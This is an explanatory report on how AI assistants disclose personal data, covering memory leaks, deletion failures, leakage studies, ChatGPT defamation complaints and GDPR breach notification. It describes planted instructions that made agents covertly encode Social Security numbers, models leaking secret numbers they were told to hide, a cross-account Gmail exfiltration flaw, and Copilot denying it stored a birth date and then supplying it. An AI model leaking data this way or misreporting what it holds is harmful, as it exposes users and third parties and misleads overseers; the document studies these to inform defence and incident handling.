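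In a later conversation, the model has only the text of the memory entries that the software adds to its context. If the software recorded the father's question as "user takes prostate medication", nothing in the context shows that someone else was using the assistant that day.

Jarin and colleagues measured how much five assistants save unprompted. They invented two people, gave each 83 personal attributes, such as debts, illnesses and relatives' names, and worked these into ordinary requests on free accounts in June and July 2026. They made most of the values unusual so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them. They then deleted the chat history, left the saved memory in place, and looked for the attributes in the assistants' answers and on the page where users can view their memories. Finally, they deleted everything and asked again.

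| Assistant | Attributes found in memory by any method | Attributes on the user's memory page | Answers to direct questions that still disclosed the attribute after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 0.6% |

An empty memory page is weak evidence that memory wasn't the source. Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed none of the attributes, yet direct questions recovered about a third of them. Asking the assistant "What do you remember about me?" can also miss stored data. That question recovered 31% of the attributes from ChatGPT, while separate questions about each attribute recovered 71%. Copilot answered that it had not stored a birth date, then supplied the date in response to a different prompt.

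### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. OpenAI tells users to delete both, and to remove the information from the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. Someone who misses one of these may think that deletion has failed. For example, if the father's pharmacy has emailed a receipt to a mailbox that the assistant can read, the assistant can find the prescription again after the memory is deleted.

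Users can't access every copy of the personal details in their chats. Software that searches old chats usually relies on an index, a separate store arranged for fast lookup, and a summary may combine details from dozens of conversations. If the provider deletes a chat without updating the index or the summary, details from that chat can still end up in the context of a later one.

Jarin and colleagues asked again 48 hours after full deletion and conclude that all five assistants still leaked. The evidence is thin for Claude and Gemini. Two OpenAI models labelled the answers, with 99% and 94% accuracy on a human-checked sample, so labelling errors alone could produce a rate of 0.6%. Labelling errors can't plausibly explain ChatGPT's 26.7% rate. Guessing can't either, because ChatGPT's answers included details such as ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa. Slow deletion might explain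 it, since OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems. Repeating the test after a month would help distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion.

### "It knew something I never told it"

Temporary chats never create memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to AI Toolbox's guide to OpenAI's help pages. A user who expects a temporary chat to ignore saved memories may mistake their own saved details for a leak.

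Users can also add details to memory unintentionally by pasting text. Jarin and colleagues pasted emails and documents that contained phrases such as "remember this", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The share of attributes that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and legal names, from ordinary conversation, but it stored half of them from the pasted text. The pasted text included only the account holder's own details, but real emails often contain other people's. If a colleague writes "please remember I'm in hospital until Thursday", the assistant could save that too, perhaps as a fact about the user.

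An assistant's memory can contain facts that nobody typed. If a user asks about folic acid and then about maternity leave, the assistant can infer that she is pregnant and store that, even if she never writes the word "pregnant". An investigator who searches her chats for that word will find nothing and may wrongly rule out memory as the source of the disclosure. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark that addresses privacy risks that build up across sessions in this way.

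An assistant connected to a user's mailbox may use a message that the user has never opened. This is one way an agent like Instinct's could display a stranger's financial document, if somebody had sent it to the wrong address.

### Memories that reach the wrong reader

The person who notices a memory disclosure may not have an account with the assistant, as when they receive an email it sent. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails and counted a leak when an email contained a stored detail that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. This happened in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including relatives' names, a mother's maiden name and a miscarriage. The researchers designed the prompts to draw memories out, so the rate for everyday email is probably much lower.

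Whether such an email is a privacy failure depends on who receives it and why. For example, a landlord usually doesn't need to know about an illness that a doctor does. Researchers call this view of privacy contextual integrity. Mireshghallah, who co-wrote the position paper on privacy and memorization, built the CIMemories benchmark around it with Mangaokar and other colleagues. The benchmark gives a model an invented user's stored memories and a task, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Labels mark whether each memory is appropriate to share for each task, so putting medical history in a loan application counts as a violation. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models had violation rates of up to 69%.

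Further training can make this worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which used the same benchmark, describes how a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may volunteer private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A developer that suddenly receives several complaints of this kind should check whether it has just released a new version of the model.

### Leaks that a text search misses

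Benchmarks like this usually test whether the answer states the memory, verbatim or paraphrased, or clearly implies it. But a memory can change an answer without appearing in it. If the context includes the fact that a user is pregnant, the assistant might recommend restaurants without mentioning wine, and a search for "pregnant" would find nothing.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether such traces are strong enough to detect. They took 15 memories from one CIMemories profile, put a random selection into the context of Claude Opus 4.6, and gave it the benchmark's ordinary tasks. Because they knew which memories were in the context for each answer, they could train a small model to judge from the answer alone whether a particular memory had been there. For comparison, they asked another model to look for explicit mentions.

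The trained model detected 64% of the memories that were present, while the search for explicit mentions detected 8%. But the model also raised false alarms for 32% of the absent memories, compared with 2.4% for the search. When the researchers made the model strict enough to match the search's false alarm rate, it detected 14% of the memories present, 1.7 times as many as the search. One of the memories it detected never came up in the answer.

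This is good evidence that memories leave hidden traces, at least for the one profile and one model tested, but the detector is too inaccurate to use for deciding an individual complaint. If a memory was in the context for 50 of 1,000 answers, the detector would flag 32 of those 50 and about 303 of the other 950, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

The company can do better by reading the stored context to see whether the memory entry was there. To test whether the entry affected the answer, engineers can repeat the request 100 times with it and 100 times without it. If wine is missing from 60 answers with the pregnancy entry and only 5 without it, the entry almost certainly caused the difference.

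### Secret numbers

Fairoze and colleagues also put random numbers into the context of eight models and told the models never to reveal them. All eight refused direct requests. The researchers then gave the models harmless tasks, such as listing random numbers of the same length, and trained decoders to work out the secret numbers from the answers.

One proposed explanation is that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it. Suppose the secret is 47 and the model lists 500 two-digit numbers. If every value were equally likely, each would appear about five times, and there would be less than a 1% chance of 47 never appearing. Its absence therefore suggests that 47 is the secret, even though a search for "47" would find nothing.

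| Model | Digits recovered, two-digit secret | Digits recovered, four-digit secret |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | Between 63% and 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | Between 63% and 89% |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | Between 63% and 89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano | Far fewer | No better than the 10% expected from guessing |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the eighth model, also leaked heavily. For four-digit secrets, the decoders got the whole number right 82% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results are for the prompt and decoder that worked best on each model. The models leaked almost nothing in open-ended tasks.

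Stronger warnings could increase leakage. With Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder did no better than guessing after a terse instruction to keep the number private, but it recovered 64% of the digits after a long, emphatic policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily regardless of the wording. A developer that responds to a memory complaint by adding "never reveal this" to the hidden instructions should test whether the change helps.

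The disclosures in the experiments with US Social Security numbers relied on planted instructions, so the results are easy to misread. Fairoze and colleagues put invented nine-digit numbers into the files of a personal assistant agent. Neither of the two models they tested disclosed a number in 350 direct requests. When the researchers planted an instruction to encode each digit as a count of exclamation marks, they recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

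In 69 of its 70 trials, Claude wrote the number in plain digits while working out the encoding, so a literal search of its full output would have caught nearly all of them. Gemini never wrote the number in plain digits, so the same search would have missed all of its leaks.

### The ChatGPT flaw reported in September 2026

Planted instructions can also make an assistant send a user's data to another account. On 8 September 2026, according to OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026), the security company Check Point reported a flaw in ChatGPT that allowed this. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question normally, but in the same turn it also retrieved data from the victim's connected Gmail account and sent it to the attacker's ChatGPT session.

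The attacker could reach whatever the victim's session could reach. Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, lists Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, GitHub, uploaded files and chat history as other possible targets. The victim's only clue was a "Talked to Gmail" label, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail. A user's question about why that label is next to an unrelated answer, such as one about holiday plans, warrants an urgent check of the logs, even though the user may only sound puzzled.

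OpenAI shut down the internal service that had carried the data between accounts. According to Divya, the route was already closed when Check Point published its report. Neither Divya nor TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* says when Check Point told OpenAI, so it is unclear how long OpenAI took to respond. In a statement carried by medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), Check Point says it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that both cases involved the same internal service. That break-in was in July, so Check Point knew of the flaw more than a month before publishing it.

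The dates are clearer for two similar flaws. On 18 June 2025, the security company Radware reported a way to steal Gmail data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem by early August, according to The Record. Radware had not seen anyone exploit it. In October 2026, *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) described how opening a shared ChatGPT link could let an attacker read the victim's private conversations. Goyal's team reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI confirmed it on 21 October and fixed it on 26 October, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026).

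These attacks are hard to spot in ordinary access logs because the victim's own session reads the victim's data with valid permissions. The access is suspicious only because the user never asked for it.

### Records an investigator needs

| Record | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Memory entries as they stood at the time of the answer, including any the user can't see | Had the assistant stored the detail? |
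| Origin and date of each entry | Which chat, file or email did it come from, and who might have been using the account? |
| The assembled context | Did the detail reach the model for this answer? |
| Tool calls, with their times, search terms, results and destinations | Did the assistant read a mailbox or file, did the user ask for that, and where did the data go? |

The assembled context is the best place to start tracing a disclosed detail. If the detail isn't there, the model didn't get it from memory or a connected account for that answer. If it is there, its position should identify the memory entry, old chat or tool result it came from. For an inferred memory, the origin record has to list every conversation the software used, since no single one contains the fact.

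Companies need to save these records before advising a worried user to delete anything. Under zero data retention, the provider may have no context to examine.

In the insurance example, the context would contain the entry about prostate medication, and the origin record would lead to a chat on the woman's own account in March. The company could then tell her, without searching anyone else's account, that no other customer's data was involved. It should still be careful how much it explains, because she may not know about her father's illness, and quoting his conversation to her would disclose it a second time. Giving her the date and asking whether anyone else uses the account would usually be enough.

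## False statements that mix in real personal details

An AI assistant's answer can combine accurate personal details with serious false claims about the same person. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that he had received a 21-year sentence for murdering them and trying to murder their brother. Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, but nobody has ever accused him of a crime.

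The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. Holmen had already written to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". According to DLN News (2025), OpenAI said publicly that it had since updated the version of ChatGPT involved. The newer version searches the web when someone asks about a person, and noyb accepts in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that it no longer calls Holmen a murderer. DLN News adds that a couple more searches for his name produced other invented claims.

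### How true and invented details end up in one answer

noyb's complaint doesn't explain where the true details came from, but next-word prediction can produce such a mix. The question "Who is" followed by a full name usually introduces somebody notable, so the answer tends to begin with a reason why people have heard of him. If the model has learned little about the man, it can still continue with something that often puts private people in the news, such as a crime. Once it has written "tragic event", a death, a trial and a prison sentence all become more likely. Models can invent a user's message in much the same way.

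Nothing in this process marks which details the model has learned and which it is making up. "Trondheim" could be a memorized fact, a detail from Holmen's earlier chats, or a guess, since it is one of Norway's largest cities.

Lucky guesses could explain why some false statements include correct personal details. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model about themselves, and it invents a crime for 1 in 100 of them. If it guesses the right home town one time in ten and the right number of sons and daughters one time in thirty, about three of the 1,000 invented crimes would have both details right. Those three people would be the ones to report a disclosure, as with invented phone numbers. OpenAI could check this explanation by asking the model about invented Norwegians as controls, as in a test for memorization.

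In other cases the model has clearly learned something real about the person. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, among those found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, a company linked to the country's central bank. Hood had worked there and the case was real, but his lawyers say he reported the bribes. Many people named in articles about a bribery case are defendants, so a model that has connected Hood's name with the case may give him the wrong role.

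The true details make the false ones easier to believe. A neighbour of Holmen's would know the town and the three sons, but would have no quick way to check a conviction. Correct details are a fairly good reason to trust an answer written by a person, who has probably looked the man up, but not one written by a model, which may have guessed the number of sons and invented the crime. The details also make it clear which Holmen the answer is about. In Hood's case, a quick check could make the false claim more believable, because it would turn up a real scandal at his employer.

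Models can also invent supporting evidence. *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) describes how ChatGPT accused Turley, a law professor in Washington, of sexually harassing someone on a student trip to Alaska. The trip never happened, and the Washington Post article that ChatGPT cited did not exist.

A task force of EU data protection authorities concluded that users were likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as accurate "regardless of their actual accuracy", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. Holmen told noyb he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

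### What the answer does to the person

A single answer can harm someone in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Outcome | Possible example in Holmen's case | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim | The murder conviction | Readers believe something untrue | Stop the model from making the claim |
| A true detail exposed | The three sons, if the model had learned about them | Readers learn something private | Find the source and block the detail |
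| An invented detail that happens to be true | The three sons, if the model guessed | Readers learn something private | Stop the model from guessing; there is no source to remove |

noyb also points out that the real age gap between Holmen's sons is "eerily similar" to the gap between the invented boys of 7 and 10. But a gap of about three years is common between siblings, so this says little about whether the model had learned anything.

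True guesses are easy to overlook because the company can honestly say that the model made them up. About one adult in ten has diabetes. If a model invented that diagnosis for 1,000 named adults, roughly 100 of the diagnoses would be correct, and anyone who read them would have learned a real medical fact about someone. Those 100 people couldn't ask for a correction, since the statement is accurate, so they would have to ask the company to erase it or object to its use.

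### Why the complaints are about accuracy

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires a controller to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data, so both rules can apply to something a model invented.

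noyb's complaint for Holmen relies on Article 5(1)(d) alone. This was probably the easiest case to make, because Holmen needs only the answer and proof that it is false. A security complaint would have to show a breach of security, and the evidence for one would be in OpenAI's records. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, there was no intruder, and the only person known to have received the answer was Holmen himself. The accuracy rules also offer what he wants, which is for ChatGPT to stop making the claim.

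noyb had made a similar argument a year earlier about a much less serious error. In April 2024, it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. OpenAI told him that it could block data on certain prompts but couldn't correct it. It also didn't disclose where the wrong date had come from. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation that factual accuracy in such models "remains an area of active research".

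noyb considers blocking insufficient because the false data stays in the system, and the GDPR covers data that a company holds as well as data it shows to others. This is a reasonable argument about a wrong date that the model has memorized. It is weaker for Holmen, because the model may have made up the murder as it wrote the answer, and then there would be no stored story to erase.

noyb also wants OpenAI to fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. Taken literally, this would mean teaching the model facts about a private man's life. Most people in his position would presumably prefer it to answer that it has no information about them.

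OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The task force said that such warnings help people avoid misreading the output but are not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. noyb treats the warnings as an admission that OpenAI's model cannot comply with the GDPR. That reading seems too strong, because Article 5(1)(d) requires reasonable steps, not perfect output. The dispute is over which steps are reasonable. Adding web search appears to have stopped the murder story, so OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nothing could have been done.

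No regulator has publicly decided either complaint. Austria's authority attempted a settlement in May 2024, and OpenAI sent Schrems a reply that noyb thought incomplete. The case then went to Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, still listed it as pending in December 2025.

noyb tried to keep Holmen's complaint out of Ireland. It argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was probably a formality, with 22 employees visible on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer roles, and no real say over the model. The Irish commission nevertheless became the lead authority by 30 June 2025. On 24 November 2026, noyb's log of the case still showed it as pending, with no new entry for almost 17 months. The log contains only what noyb adds to it, so the commission may have done work that doesn't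 appear there.

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) reports on five years of supervising AI products. It has sections of observations on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or correction. The report covers voluntary discussions with companies, not formal inquiries, so it gives little indication of how the commission will decide the two complaints.

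OpenAI still doesn't promise to correct its models' output. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, says the company will consider requests "based on applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models".

### When a false statement should still open an incident

Even if Holmen's case is legally about accuracy, OpenAI had good reason to investigate it as a possible disclosure, because the detail about the three sons could have come from a private document or another person's chat. Staff who handle correction requests ask whether a statement is wrong and whether to suppress it. They have no particular reason to ask where the correct details came from, so they could handle the murder claim properly and still miss a leak. The company might have deleted the logs by the time anyone thought to check.

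The GDPR normally gives a company a month to answer a correction request, which is a long time for an assistant to keep producing the false claim that a man killed his children.

The main objection is that there are too many correction requests for any company to investigate every wrong date or job title as an incident. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, about 210 a day. Most probably concerned account details, but the total doesn't separate them from complaints about ChatGPT's answers.

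However, it could do so when an answer contains a correct detail that isn't public, or an accusation serious enough to put someone in danger. The answer in Holmen's complaint would qualify, unlike the one about Schrems's date of birth.

The OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classes Holmen's case as an incident on the ground that the answer directly harmed his reputation. That overstates the evidence, since noyb said in its complaint only that the answer could harm him if it spread in his community.

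### Blocking whole names

OpenAI had used a much cruder remedy for some people. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped mid-answer and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that including the name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the television presenter David Faber and the Italian data protection official Guido Scorza.

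Zittrain asked OpenAI about the block and described it in an article reprinted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). The block seemed to be a separate filter that checked the text after the model generated it. ChatGPT could discuss Zittrain normally if it used his middle initial, or if a user told it to write "banana" in place of his name. The filter didn't apply to the API, so other companies' products could still repeat a false claim that ChatGPT blocked.

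OpenAI told Zittrain that it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or to prevent persistent hallucinations. The filter dated from early 2023. Hood may have been the first person on the list, because OpenAI agreed that April to filter out the false statements about him after he threatened to sue. Scorza had publicly asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from using his personal information.

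From outside, it is hard to see a consistent rule for which names OpenAI put on the list. Zittrain had never complained, but OpenAI apparently spot-checked the names of a few professors and added his after seeing what ChatGPT made up. Turley says the company never contacted him. Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation, was not on the list.

ChatGPT blocked the name "David Mayer" by mistake. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) reports that OpenAI first said ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy, then said one of its tools had wrongly flagged the name. OpenAI lifted the block by 3 December.

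While the block lasted, it affected everyone called David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list with a David Mayer on it. One man of that name, a theatre historian who died in 2023, had already faced travel restrictions because a Chechen militant on a watch list used the name as an alias. Filtering a phone number avoids most of this trouble because a number usually belongs to one person at a time.

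The block also let strangers interfere with ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint letters in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could have kept ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

A name filter also blocks true statements about the person. ChatGPT went from calling Turley a harasser to being unable to mention him at all, a choice he compares to being "gangster or a ghost". A private person like Holmen might gladly accept the filter, but it harms a professor or mayor whose work depends on people being able to find them.

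OpenAI told Zittrain in 2024 that a more refined tool was on its to-do list. It now has a removal procedure that sounds narrower than blocking whole names. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* offers to stop "certain personal information" from appearing in answers, and people can apply without an account. The page doesn't explain how the removal works technically, so OpenAI may still block some whole names.

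Applicants have to supply evidence that a statement is wrong, because OpenAI says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". Holmen could probably do this with an official record showing no convictions. Turley would find it harder, since no authority certifies that a trip to Alaska never took place.

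## When a disclosure must be notified under the GDPR

The GDPR requires a company to notify others only if there was a personal data breach. The company may then have 72 hours to tell a regulator, and in serious cases it must also tell the people affected. ChatGPT's false story about Holmen may have infringed the GDPR's accuracy rules, but an inaccurate answer doesn't by itself create a duty to notify.

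### What counts as a breach and whom to tell

Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The main guidance on applying this definition is *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). A breach can be accidental, as when an insurer emails a claim form to the wrong customer. In most reports about AI assistants, a screenshot already shows some kind of disclosure, and the difficult part is deciding whether there was a breach of security.

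A controller that has had a breach has up to three duties, depending on the risk to people:

- It must record every breach, even a harmless one, along with the effects and what it did about them. Under Article 33, the record must let the authority check that the company followed the rules.
- It must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. If it misses the deadline, it must explain why.
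- Under Article 34, it must tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

A company that can't tell whether a disclosure puts anyone at risk should notify the authority, because the GDPR requires notification unless a risk is unlikely.

Suppose a leak between users caused a woman's name, address and mobile number to appear at the end of a stranger's letter of complaint. One person saw her details and reported them, which limits the harm. The company might reasonably decide that she faces some risk but not a high one, and notify only the authority. But the disclosure could endanger her life if she had moved to escape a violent partner, which the company usually has no way of knowing. Companies have to consider how serious the consequences could be as well as how likely they are.

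Under Article 34, a company need not tell people if the data was encrypted, for example, or if it has since taken steps that remove the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. This works for 10,000 subscribers to the same service, but not for one woman without an account, because an announcement that identified her would disclose her details again.

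The first notice to the authority doesn't have to be complete. It should describe the breach, roughly how many people it affects, the likely consequences and the company's response, but the company can supply details in phases as it learns them. In June 2026 the EDPB adopted a common form, *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026), and opened it for comments until August. The EDPB has not yet decided when national authorities will start using the form.

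*Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a guide by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, gives the maximum fine for failing to notify as €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. Poor security is a separate infringement, so a company with excellent security can still be fined for failing to notify a breach.

### When the 72 hours start

The notification period starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which may be later than the first report. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. Until then, the controller may carry out a short investigation to find out whether a breach has happened.

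The guidelines don't set a number of hours for this first inquiry, but the EDPB expects it to begin as soon as possible and finish soon after the alert, except in unusual cases. A company can't postpone the deadline by leaving reports unread, because the EDPB may treat a failure to act on an alert as a failure to notify. If a breach had caused Abraham's calls, Google would have found it hard to justify taking 48 days to answer him.

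In one of the EDPB's examples, someone tells a company that they have accidentally received a customer's data, and provides evidence. The EDPB treats the company as aware immediately, but it is assuming that the data is genuine, as it would be in a misdirected bank statement. A screenshot of an assistant's answer proves much less, because the model may have invented the customer. The example therefore does not rule out an inquiry before the company is treated as aware.

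Vivid detail in an answer, like the stranger's wedding budget in the earlier example, is far from enough to establish a leak with reasonable certainty. A company that finds the same passage in another customer's account should assume the notification period has started. If a second customer recognises the text as their own, the company should count the period from that moment. Tracing one request usually shouldn't take more than a day or two, provided the records exist.

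### How the definition applies to the five sources

| Source of the text | Did security fail? | Was there a personal data breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Disputed | Probably, if the text came from private data such as users' chats; probably not, if it came from a public web page |
| Retrieval | Not if the page was open to everyone | Only if the assistant reached something that the user had no right to see |
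| The user's own context or memory | Not if only the user saw the data | Usually only if somebody else received the data |
| Cross-user leak | Yes | Yes |
| Confabulation | No | No, even if an invented detail happens to be true |

Memory features produce some borderline cases. Suppose an assistant emails a user's landlord about a broken boiler and mentions the user's miscarriage, which it had stored in memory months earlier. This resembles a clerk putting the wrong document in an envelope, which companies routinely report as a breach, although the user did ask the assistant to email the landlord. The flaw that Check Point found in ChatGPT is a much clearer case. It let an attacker's account receive a victim's Gmail data, which would have been a breach if someone had exploited it.

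If an assistant invents a phone number that belongs to somebody, there is no breach, because the company's security wasn't protecting that number. The person still has their other rights under the GDPR. A company that closes a report as confabulation is therefore also deciding that it has nothing to notify, and it should record how it ruled out a leak in case a regulator asks.

### Public data is not exempt

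The GDPR covers publicly available personal data. People sometimes claim otherwise, perhaps because several US privacy laws exclude such data, or because they misread a narrow rule in Article 9. That rule lifts the ban on using sensitive data, such as a person's religion, if the person has "manifestly made" it public, but the rest of the GDPR still applies.

In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law applied even to files containing only information that had already been published. The case arose under the directive that preceded the GDPR. A Finnish company had collected public tax records and printed them in a newspaper, covering about 1.2 million people. An associated company let anyone look up a named person's details, including their income, by text message. That service isn't very different from a chatbot with web search.

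Article 14 of the GDPR also implies that public data is covered. A company that gets someone's personal data from a source other than that person must normally tell them what the source was and whether it was publicly accessible. There would be no reason to require the second detail if public data were exempt.

Public availability does matter when a company assesses the risk of a breach. The EDPB says that disclosing data that is already public may pose no likely risk, in which case the company need not notify the authority. This would apply to Gray's business number, which he had put on his own website, but less clearly to Novak's old address, which was in a PDF that hardly anyone would have opened. A company should ask how easily the recipient could have found the data without the assistant.

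### Whether reproducing memorized data is a breach

Suppose a model gives a user a man's phone number that it memorized from a forum post. Nobody broke into the system and no server mixed up two accounts, but the model's training had made this output likely. The question is whether that counts as a failure of the developer's security.

There is a good argument that an assistant's disclosure of private details results from a breach of security. In the guidelines' chapter on *Personal data breach notification*, the EDPB says security includes protection against "unauthorised or unlawful processing". Developers train assistants to withhold private details and often filter their output. If a user gets the details anyway, a measure meant to protect the person has failed. The attack by Nasr and colleagues on ChatGPT also looks like ordinary security research, since they bypassed a protective measure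 and warned OpenAI before publishing.

The opposing argument relies on the words "of security" in the definition of a breach. The EDPB describes every personal data breach as a type of security incident, and if any unlawful disclosure counted as a breach, those words would add nothing. The GDPR has other rules for products that handle data badly by design. A developer needs a legal basis for training on the forum post, must limit the data it uses, and must build data protection into the product under Article 25. On this view, the man may have a strong complaint about something other than a breach.

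There is also a practical objection, though it seems weaker than the argument from the wording. Models memorize details about many people, so a developer could be in breach all the time, and it would be unclear when the 72 hours began. But a website with an old security hole may also expose thousands of people for years, and regulators still expect its owner to notify them after discovering the hole.

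A sensible test for a breach is whether the data reached someone whom appropriate security should have kept from getting it. If a developer fine-tunes a model on private chats and the model repeats one to a stranger, the disclosure meets this test. If the model repeats a man's number that is still on a public forum, the disclosure is probably not a breach, because anyone could already get the number, though it may be unlawful for other reasons. The case for a breach is stronger if he deleted his post years ago, because the developer's copy might be one of the last.

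Under this test, a missing filter can be a security failure if a careful developer would have had one, because Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. A developer therefore doesn't benefit from installing no safeguards.

No regulator appears to have publicly decided whether a model's output of memorized personal data counts as a breach. A developer that concludes it wasn't a breach should write down its reasons while the evidence is fresh. This takes about an hour and would help if an authority later disagreed.

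### Whether a model holds personal data

Regulators have also disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that they don't, because a language model learns mathematical relationships between tokens of text and stores no record about a particular person. The authority added that a correct personal detail in an answer may be a coincidence, and that attacks to extract training data may take disproportionate effort. In its view, people have rights over an assistant's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

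The EDPB reached a different conclusion in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the request of the Irish authority. It said that authorities must assess each model separately. They should treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if they are satisfied that people are very unlikely to be able to extract the training subjects' data from it or obtain that data through queries, even by accident. Developers can support a claim of anonymity with evidence such as tests against known attacks.

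The EDPB didn't say how small the probability must be. An upper bound from repeated testing might not convince a regulator if millions of people use the assistant and can word their questions however they like.

The extraction experiments on GPT-2 and ChatGPT support the EDPB's view, and the ChatGPT attack cost $200, which is hard to call disproportionate effort. A model's weights can contain personal data even though, as Hamburg rightly says, nobody can open them and read a person's entry. In the same way, a compressed file contains text that nobody can read without decompressing it.

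If a user has already received an answer containing personal data, the disclosure could be a breach on either view, because Hamburg accepts that the GDPR covers personal data in the output and Article 4(12) isn't limited to stored data. The disagreement matters more if someone steals the weights. On the EDPB's view, the developer may have lost control of personal data and may have to notify the authority. If the weights contain no personal data, as Hamburg argues, their theft alone would not be a personal data breach.

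In September 2025, the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind the codes. The ruling has little relevance to memorized contact details, since a name next to a phone number identifies the person to anyone who reads it.

Two copyright rulings in November 2025 considered whether AI models contain copies of their training data. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that the copies in their weights could infringe copyright. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it didn't store them. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data, but the Munich case is closer to one where a model has memorized a phone number, because simple prompts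 made OpenAI's models reproduce the lyrics.

### One report and two deadlines

Many assistants involve two companies, which can make the deadline harder to work out. Suppose a company called Briefly sells a letter-writing assistant that runs on a large developer's model. Briefly decides how and why the service uses its customers' data, so it is the controller, and the developer is its processor. Suppose another company, Homewise, has the same arrangement with the developer.

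| Time | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | A Briefly customer reports a letter that ends with a stranger's name, address and mobile number | None yet |
| Monday 11:00 | Briefly finds no search, file or memory containing the details and sends the request identifier to the developer | None yet |
| Tuesday 15:30 | The developer finds that Briefly's customer received a letter written for a Homewise customer | The developer must tell Homewise without undue delay |
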